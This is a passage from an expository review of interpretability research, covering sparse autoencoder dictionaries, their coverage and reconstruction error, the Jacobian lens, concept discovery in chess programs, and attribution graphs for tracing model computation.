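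This also affects claims about shared concepts. Two models could each have a latent that is active on 20 of the 100 rain passages. If the two sets of 20 are unrelated, they will overlap on only about four passages. Both latents would get the label "rain" and an excellent score, but they would mostly be active on different inputs. Anyone who used the label to predict either latent's activity would be wrong about 80 of the 100 passages.

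### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Readability scores need a baseline from untrained networks, just as similarity scores do. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had weights drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced, and others had Pythia's initial weights from before training.

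The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama-3.1-70B to label them and test the labels by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the tester ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Random copies of the smallest Pythia model scored lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as the models grew, and the scores for trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped.

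The test can still detect bad labels. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. The labels for that model's latents scored close to chance.

A random network probably does well because it still treats each word consistently, so an SAE can find a latent for "free", and the label "the word free" will be correct. To check this, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the random ones, it tended to stay low, with latents responding to one token or a few.

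High average scores thus show that labels fit the latents, but not that the latents represent anything the model learned. A report that 90% of a model's latents are readable is hard to interpret without the same figure for a randomized copy. The trained model's features may still be readable, since the labels may be right for both networks.

Other tests do separate trained networks from random ones. Stable features almost disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights. Heap and colleagues mention earlier research on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language is an unusually easy case, because many of its concepts appear rarely and closely match particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare. A feature that recurs across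 training runs and responds to many different words for the same idea is therefore better evidence of a shared human concept than a high labelling score.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found readable directions without an SAE or a labelling model. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Each direction corresponds to a word in the model's vocabulary, so it has a name from the start.

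Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the output. The effect depends on the text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts to get a table J for each layer. If W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token, then, apart from a rescaling step, the scores for an activation x are

scores = W · J · x

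The highest-scoring tokens are a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

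This is stronger evidence of readability than a labelling score, because the word correctly predicts the effect of changing the activation. Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, which is also encouraging for a compact explanation.

But the named directions explain only a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of points that a few of these directions can build. At every layer they measured, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

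That small part has a large effect on some tasks. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept, such as a particular sport, into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped in a different item from the same category. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, with both changes scaled to the same size.

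Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the model had to report the line's length or use it in a further step.

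To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on multi-step factual questions almost to zero. It also badly damaged translation, summarising and sonnet writing, but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less than the answers to the multi-step questions.

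These results don't give a single figure for how much of the computation passes through the J-space. The removal test may understate the share, because the researchers left other active directions in place and chose not to remove words the model was about to output. The 10% figure also doesn't mean that the other 90% is unreadable. The SAE features outside the J-space were mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping, and a person might well understand a feature for a part of speech. But the results do show that a list of the words represented in the J-space, however readable, leaves out much of how a model produces fluent text.

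The lens has other limits. It can only name concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It also doesn't show how the words in a list are related, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Some lists made no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers the output was mostly noise. The models tested all came from one developer, so the results are evidence that people can read part of what Claude represents, but not that separately trained models share it.

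### Training a model to use human concepts

If an ordinary model's features are hard to read, a developer could instead train the model to use concepts that people have already named. Guide Labs takes this approach with its Steerling models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the company labels the training text with more than 33,000 human concepts and inserts a module between the main network and the output. The module splits the activation into three parts:

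activation = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known concepts come from the list of 33,000, and the model finds the discovered ones itself. Since the output step is linear, a token's score is the exact sum of each part's contribution. A score of 5 might consist of 3 from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the residual.

Guide Labs trained models across three orders of magnitude of computing power and tracked four measures: how accurately the module detects known concepts, how separate it keeps them from discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words that a concept promotes match its human label. All four improved with more computing power. Larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more training text mainly improved the match with human labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model, three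 measures were close to the predictions from smaller models, and separation was better than predicted.

The post attributes this to the training method and doesn't claim that larger models become more readable by themselves. Guide Labs developed the models and the method, so it has an interest in the result, and it made all the measurements it presents. These measurements test the properties that the training rewards. They are reasonable checks that the training worked, but a model could do well on them while doing most of its reasoning in a form that nobody understands. The exact split applies only to the last step, after the main network has already determined which concepts should be active, and explaining how it does that is still the original problem.

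The approach also makes models converge by design, because every model trained on the same labels learns the same vocabulary. But that vocabulary doesn't cover the discovered concepts, which have no human labels in advance.

### Chess concepts without human teachers

Language models learn from what people write, so it isn't surprising to find human concepts in them. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations. This is good evidence that people and machines can arrive at some of the same concepts by working on the same problem, although it doesn't show how much AlphaZero's play depends on those concepts.

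Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess program, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to its choice of move. If a concept is present in half of the test positions, guessing gives 50%, so the lowest of these figures may mean that they detected nothing. The deeper layers might still contain the concepts in a form their methods missed, but a person looking for familiar ideas there would find few.

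In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. They published a later account as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

Researchers ran 17,184 chess positions through AlphaZero and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In two late layers, positions from AlphaZero's own games covered more directions than positions from grandmasters' games. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games covered fewer directions than the grandmasters' did, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games didn't explain the result. The researchers concluded that these layers might contain concepts absent from human play.

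To find a concept, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, which explores many possible continuations. They compared the continuation the search selected with worse ones and looked for a direction with few non-zero entries along which the selected continuation scored higher at every step. That direction is a candidate for what led AlphaZero to select that continuation.

Schut and colleagues then kept a candidate concept only if it met two conditions. Studying examples of it had to help another AI system play similar positions, and it had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The first condition tests whether one machine can learn the concept from another, which is a kind of agreement between models. The researchers worked with the grandmasters to test separately whether people could learn it.

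In one example, most players would continue a direct attack on Black's king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which took pressure off the king and gave Black time to respond. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

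In the experiment, the grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The teaching didn't always work, however, and Schut and colleagues describe one concept that it conveyed and one that it didn't.

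The study had only four players, so it is hard to know whether they learned the particular concepts or got a better general sense of how AlphaZero plays. Also, because the researchers discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another AI system, the success of the lessons doesn't indicate what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

### Readable without a name

If people can learn a concept, as in the grandmasters' lessons, the lack of a word for it shouldn't stop it from counting as human-readable. People learn what "sarcasm" means largely from examples, and somebody had to invent the word. Once a few players recognise AlphaZero's manoeuvre, they can name it and use the name with one another.

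Being able to predict when the feature will be active matters more than having a word for it. By that standard, the chess study is promising but incomplete, because it tested whether the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves, and a player can find the right move for a different reason. A direct test would be to show them new positions, including some where a similar-looking plan would fail, and ask which ones contain the concept. If they did well, it would be reasonable to call the concept readable for them, even if they couldn't define it. It might still be unreadable for a beginner, who lacks the concepts the lesson builds on.

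Unnamed concepts make an explanation longer, because a reader who doesn't know a concept needs a set of examples instead of a word. If each of a million latents took an hour to learn, one person would need about 500 years of full-time study to learn them all.

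## Rare concepts and unexplained variance in large models

An explanation can use only the features that somebody has found, and even dictionaries with tens of millions of latents leave much of a large model's activity unexplained. Some of what they miss is probably ordinary features too rare for an SAE of that size to learn. A larger dictionary would find more of these, which would mainly make the explanation longer. Some of the missing activity may not consist of separate directions at all, in which case adding latents wouldn't help much and the explanation might need a different vocabulary.

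### Concepts that large dictionaries miss

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents.

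Many of these latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and also in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The researchers tested how complete the dictionaries were by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active latents on the last token. A language model labelled the latents, and a person judged whether any label was specific to the concept.

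Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many areas. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A reader could work out the concept from those two, and omitting a separate entry for it would shorten the dictionary. However, the explanation would then have to include which combinations the model treats as meaningful.

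Templeton and colleagues also tested what determines whether a concept gets its own latent. They took about 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones seldom did. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. With 12 million working latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

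If the pattern continued, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. This is a large extrapolation from three SAEs and from concepts with one-word names. The counts were also rough, since a search for the element "lead" finds the verb too. Because the SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training text, the experiment can't show whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAEs' training text or in the model's.

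A larger dictionary also needs more training data. If an SAE needed a thousand examples of a concept to learn it, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

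*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of similar size that OpenAI's researchers built for GPT-4. It had 16 million latents, only 7% of them dead, and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The number of tokens an SAE needed grew more slowly than the number of latents, so 60 times as many latents would need only about 14 times as much data. The researchers point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

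Both dictionaries describe models from 2023 and 2024. Collections for newer open models have followed, including Gemma Scope 2 in 2025 and Qwen Scope in 2026. But the number of latents in a collection doesn't show what share of a model's concepts it covers. That share depends on how many concepts the model has and how common they are, and nobody has measured either.

### How coverage depends on the distribution of concepts

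A dictionary could cover most of what a model represents at any moment and still miss nearly all of its concepts. For example, suppose a model has a billion concepts, and each one's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank. The second most common concept is then half as frequent as the first, and the millionth is a millionth as frequent. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that it may explain their result.

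Suppose also that each latent finds a different concept, starting with the most common. A dictionary of n latents then covers this share of all occurrences:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

Each sum is very close to 0.577 plus the natural logarithm of its last rank. For 34 million latents, the share is 17.92 ÷ 21.30, or 84%. But 34 million is only 3.4% of a billion concepts. If 100 concepts are active on a typical token, about 16 of them are missing from the dictionary.

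Covering the last few per cent of occurrences would take the most latents. Covering 90% would take 119 million latents, 95% would take 345 million, and 99% would take 808 million.

Even these figures overstate the dictionary's coverage. With 12 million working latents, coverage falls to 79% of occurrences and 1.2% of concepts. Real SAEs also use some latents to split concepts they already represent. Of the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

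The result depends heavily on how quickly a concept's frequency falls with its rank. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model frequency as proportional to 1/rank^(1+α) in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A larger α makes rare concepts rarer. Zipf's law corresponds to an α of 0, and one of their simulations uses 0.5. The table shows what 34 million latents would cover under several assumptions.

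| Frequency proportional to | Number of concepts | Occurrences covered | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank^1.5 | 1 billion | 99.99% | 3.4% |
| 1/rank | 100 million | 94% | 34% |
| 1/rank | 1 billion | 84% | 3.4% |
| 1/rank | 1 trillion | 64% | 0.003% |
| 1/√rank | 1 billion | 18% | 3.4% |

Even with the nearly complete coverage in the first row, if 100 concepts are active on each token, a concept from outside the dictionary appears about once every 90 tokens, which is several times a page. Someone who wanted only a general impression of the model could ignore these cases, but predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs would mean dealing with one in almost every paragraph.

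Michaud and colleagues say they don't know α for real features. The frequencies of names in text give some indication, but a model may have features for things that no single word refers to, and these could have a quite different distribution.

### The error that more latents don't remove

If missing features were the only problem, the reconstruction error should keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grow. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that it doesn't seem to. The researchers trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to the error, measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the mean. With n latents in the dictionary and k of them active at a time, the formula is

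error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n, so it stays the same however many latents there are. With 128 active latents, the formula gives these values:

| Latents in the dictionary | Part that shrinks | Constant part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
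| 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

By this estimate, the constant part already makes up about three quarters of the error at 16.8 million latents. Increasing the dictionary sixtyfold would lower the total only from 0.23 to 0.20. Doubling k, the number of active latents, reduces the constant part by about 6%. But an explanation with more active latents is harder to follow, and the formula applies only when k is much smaller than the number of entries in the activation vector.

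The researchers added the constant because the formula fitted much better with it, though they say it wasn't clear at first why there should be one. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

The constant can't be a strict limit. The researchers note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one active latent at a time, by having a latent for every possible direction. Such an SAE would list the activations without showing what they have in common. So the constant describes how SAEs of practical sizes behave, and the last row of the table goes well beyond the sizes the researchers tested.

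The remaining error had a large effect on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the 16-million-latent reconstruction, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. With zeroed activations as the baseline, the same reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss. The increase in loss came from the whole error, not only the constant part.

### Linear and nonlinear error

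Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error consists of by testing whether they could predict it from the original activation. They used the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the predictors on about 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). If an SAE reconstructs a perfectly and has no latent for b, its error is (0, b), which is a linear function of the activation. In general, if a dictionary lacks a feature, a weighted sum of the activation's entries will roughly recover the feature's strength, and so will predict the error.

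Now suppose the SAE has latents for both numbers but always rounds a to the nearest whole number. As a increases, the error repeatedly rises and falls, so no weighted sum can match it. Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear error" to mean the part that the best weighted sum can't predict.

A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the squared length of the SAE error with an R² of 70% to 95%, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. The predictions were best in the middle layers and worse in the first and last few. In most layers, predictions from the token's identity alone were much less accurate. Larger SAEs also had their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a smaller SAE can be used to predict roughly where a larger one will fail.

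Predicting the error itself, and not just its size, was harder. The R² ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for larger dictionaries. This is what one would expect if larger dictionaries pick up linear features that smaller ones lack. Engels and colleagues then divided the FVU into three parts:

- Absent features are the part of the linear error that shrinks as the dictionary grows.
- The remaining linear error is the part that would persist even in a very large dictionary, if the trends continued.
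- Nonlinear error is whatever the SAE and the best weighted sum together fail to explain.

In one middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active latents stayed the same. It fell somewhat in the other layers examined in detail, though few SAEs were available for those layers. The division between error from absent features and the remaining linear error is less certain than these measurements, because it relies on extrapolating the observed trends to dictionaries that nobody has trained.

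Engels and colleagues tested whether nonlinear error differs from linear error by training new SAEs on each component of the error from one Gemma dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automatic tests of readability. These differences support the division, but they are modest. Even the SAE trained on the linear part did badly, so linear error doesn't consist only of readable features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

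The nonlinear error also affects the model's output. Adding either component of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to the component's size.

Searching for the best combination of active latents for each activation reduced the total FVU by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of it may make more sense as part of a computation that spans several layers. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted about half of the nonlinear error, but this may be misleading because the error is partly calculated from that reconstruction.

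*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later applied the same analysis to Gemma 2 9B, with results consistent with these findings. It compared the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. Training on one subject apparently let them learn linear features that the general SAEs had missed.

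A dictionary for one subject is a practical way to find rare features, but it shortens an explanation only for someone who cares about that subject. Explaining the whole model would require one for every subject. The results also suggest that the nonlinear part remains even when an SAE captures more of the linear features.

### When one direction dominates the variance

Explained variance can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect of massive activations. These are unusually large values that appear in a few positions of the activation list, on a few tokens. Early layers produce them, and they cause later layers to attend strongly to those tokens almost regardless of what the text is about. The first token of a text is often one of these tokens.

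These values are so large that most of the variance in a middle layer can lie along a single direction, called the first principal component, or PC1. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the total FVU is a weighted average:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

Here FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. This leaves

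FVU_content ≈ FVU_total ÷ (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing the total FVU by 0.00112, the share of variance outside PC1, gives a content FVU of 0.33. The SAE therefore misses a third of the variance outside PC1, and total FVU understates this error by a factor of about 890.

Delisle and Tan measured the effect in the middle layer of several models, using SAEs with 64 active latents. The last column of the table gives the results after a correction that removes PC1 before training.

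| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Gemma SAE explains by far the smallest share of total variance of the five SAEs, but the second-largest share of the variance outside PC1. Differences in explained variance between models may therefore mainly reflect the size of their massive activations.

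The problem affects some published dictionaries more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, the content FVU was typically 2.1 times the total FVU. For Qwen Scope, the ratio was nearly 99, but removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced it to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers tested. Qwen Scope's developers had also left out extreme activations during training. The ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries.

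Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain the results of Engels and colleagues, who used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and also skipped the first 200 tokens of each text. Such activations probably don't explain the constant error in the GPT-4 formula either, because OpenAI's researchers rescaled every activation to the same length before measuring it.

### Important latents that don't recur

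Massive activations also distort rankings of which latents matter most. A common way to rank latents is to set them to zero one at a time and measure how much the model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan did this for SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

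Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features matter more than unstable ones, which seems to contradict this result. But they compared random groups of features, and Delisle and Tan found the reversal mainly among the top 150 or so. Over the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more likely to recur.

This happens because an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. It could use one latent that points exactly along PC1, or two latents that point 60 degrees to either side of it. To produce a value of 10 along PC1, each of the two latents needs a strength of 10. Each then contributes 5 along PC1 and 8.7 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel because they point in opposite directions. Limiting only the number of active latents does not favor any one solution, and each training run ends up with a different set of sideways directions.

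If a researcher removes one of the two latents, nothing cancels the other's sideways part of 8.7. The later layers then receive a large signal that the model never produced, and the loss jumps. The removed latent looks vital, but the damage comes mostly from the broken cancellation. In four of the affected models, removing only the sideways parts of the top latents reproduced 88% to 100% of the average increase in loss. These latents made up about 1% of each dictionary but dominated the top of the ranking in the worst cases.

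Delisle and Tan correct for this by subtracting the PC1 part from each activation, training the SAE on the rest, and adding the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For Qwen, the correction also reduced by 44% the increase in loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. Other remedies take less work. Leaving latents that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking works about as well for choosing reproducible latents and doesn't require retraining. In GPT-2, a penalty on the strength of active latents raised recurrence from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, because a single latent along PC1 needs less total strength than two that partly cancel.

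The corrected rankings were somewhat more useful. In one test, the researchers edited five highly ranked latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, the edits never worked in any of the three models tested. After the researchers excluded the misleading latents, the edits worked 9% of the time in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen.

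Removing PC1 leaves the larger problem of coverage unsolved. It reduced the content error by less than 5% in every model tested except Qwen. It also didn't make whole dictionaries much more reproducible, since only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred with or without it. The SAEs were small, with at most about 33,000 latents, and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so features missing from their dictionaries may account for much of the remaining error.

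### Features that are curves

SAEs assume that each feature is a single direction, and some of the unexplained activity may come from features that aren't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined such features in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fed the model sentences that differed mainly in one thing, such as the day of the week, and plotted the activations. The days lay in order around a circle. Temperatures, ages and colours also formed smooth shapes, which the researchers call manifolds.

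The shapes affected the model's predictions. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the predictions changed smoothly from one to the other.

An SAE can represent a circle in more than one way. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every position exactly if two are active at a time. But training for sparsity pushes SAEs toward using fewer active latents. With only one active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the variance unexplained, and 24 leave 0.6%. Each latent then covers one short stretch of the circle, so the dictionary breaks a single feature into many pieces.

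The error from this kind of approximation is like the rounding error in the earlier example. With eight latents, a weighted sum of the activation's entries could predict only about 5% of the error, so nearly all of it would count as nonlinear. Curved features could therefore produce some of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found. But on a simple circle, the error falls quickly as latents are added, while the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers stayed roughly constant. To explain that constant error, the shapes would have to be more complicated and have more dimensions, so that even thousands of extra latents covered them only slightly better.

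Curved features could also stop an SAE from finding rare ones. If adding more latents to a common curved feature always reduces the error a little, training may keep adding them there instead of using them for a concept that appears once in a million tokens. In an extreme simulation by Michaud and colleagues, most of an SAE's 100 million latents went to one common curved feature, and the SAE found only 3 million features. Missing features and unsuitable tools would then be part of the same problem, because the SAE would miss rare concepts partly due to its assumptions about common ones.

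It is unknown whether real SAEs behave like this, because that depends on the frequencies of features and the geometry of curved features, neither of which Michaud and colleagues could determine. They also found that when a curved feature varied in strength as well as position, their SAEs stopped adding latents to it early on. If features in real models also vary this way, curved features may cause little trouble for large dictionaries.

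Bhalla and colleagues argue that many disappointing results with SAEs arise because single directions fit the model's geometry poorly. On this view, dictionaries vary between training runs because a curve can be divided up in many equally good ways. Labels fail because one piece of a curve makes little sense alone, and strengthening one latent can push an activation off the curve. The explanation is plausible for concepts such as dates and colours. It does less to explain the unexplained variance, because an SAE can preserve a curve's shape even if the pieces are hard to recognise.

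The researchers developed a way to reassemble the shapes after training by looking for groups of latents whose activity depends on one another. On artificial data with known shapes, the method recovered the correct groups. They consider it less reliable on real models, where one latent may belong to several shapes, but the best option until better tools exist.

If such tools work, they could make explanations shorter as well as more complete. A circle with seven labelled positions takes less space than two dozen separate latents, and it shows the reader that Sunday is next to Monday. But this works only for concepts with an order or a shape, so it would not help with a table of arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays.

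## Reconstructing the computation from circuits and weights

Even a complete dictionary would only list the features a model uses. To predict what the model does, a reader also needs the rules by which some features produce others, and there can be far more rules than features.

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from ten on/off features of a restaurant review. If each feature always adds or subtracts a fixed amount, ten numbers and a starting value describe the whole model. But the word "good" should raise the rating on its own and lower it after "not", so the effect of one feature may depend on another. Giving every pair of features its own adjustment takes another 45 numbers. If every combination of the ten features could have its own rating, a table of those ratings would need 1,024 entries. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

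Networks create such dependencies through their non-linear steps. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The effect of a on the neuron's output therefore depends on b.

Most possible interactions in a real model are probably negligible. A complete set of rules never has to be longer than the weights, since the weights determine every interaction. But a list of interactions between features could easily be longer than the weights, and a reader would still have to find the few that matter on a given input.

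### Tracing one prompt at a time

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took on the smaller task of tracing how an 18-layer language model arrives at its output on a single prompt. They first built a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the feed-forward layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses its latents to predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing the input. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

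For each prompt, the researchers then added the transcoder's errors back in, so that the replacement model matched the original exactly on that prompt. They also fixed the attention pattern and the rescaling factors at their values in the original model. This makes one latent's effect on the input to another proportional to the first latent's strength. These effects are the connections in what the researchers call an attribution graph.

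The errors appear in the graph as error nodes. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* makes these graphs. It computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on the other features and on the output scores. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), the paper that describes the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Suppose a token's score is 10, of which 4 comes from a feature for Texas, 3 from a feature for capital cities and 3 from error nodes. The graph accounts for the whole score, but a reader can trace only 7 of the 10 points further back. An error node has no incoming connections because it stands for computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Error nodes make the graph match the original model exactly however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is good.

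In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, on prompts they had picked, so the figure for ordinary text could be quite different.

Errors can also build up when transcoders replace several layers at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this on a four-layer language model. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer to preserve the model's final output. Replacing one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, but replacing all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

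They trained other transcoders to work together, giving each one the activations the original model would have produced. The best of these raised the loss by only 0.18 under these conditions. When each layer instead received activations that already contained the earlier layers' errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. A faithful imitation of each layer would have done about equally well in both tests, so these transcoders had learned something that depended on the training conditions. Anthropic trained its transcoder to reproduce the layers' outputs instead, so the result may not apply to it as strongly.

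### Why the graphs don't add up

Even a very large collection of attribution graphs would not explain the whole model. Each graph treats the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The pattern and the connections are both different on a new prompt.

The graphs also record how strongly one feature influenced another, but not the rule that relates them. For the neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), a graph shows a connection of strength 1 from each feature when both are present. When only a is present, the neuron outputs 0 and the graph shows no connection. Both graphs are correct, but neither shows that the neuron activates only when both features are present, and a reader who averaged them would conclude that a has a moderate effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph, which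 someone could use to calculate the output without going back to the model.

### Splitting the weights into parts

SAEs and transcoders describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Bushnaq and colleagues instead try to divide up the weights that carry out the computation, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

VPD writes each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables, which the researchers call subcomponents:

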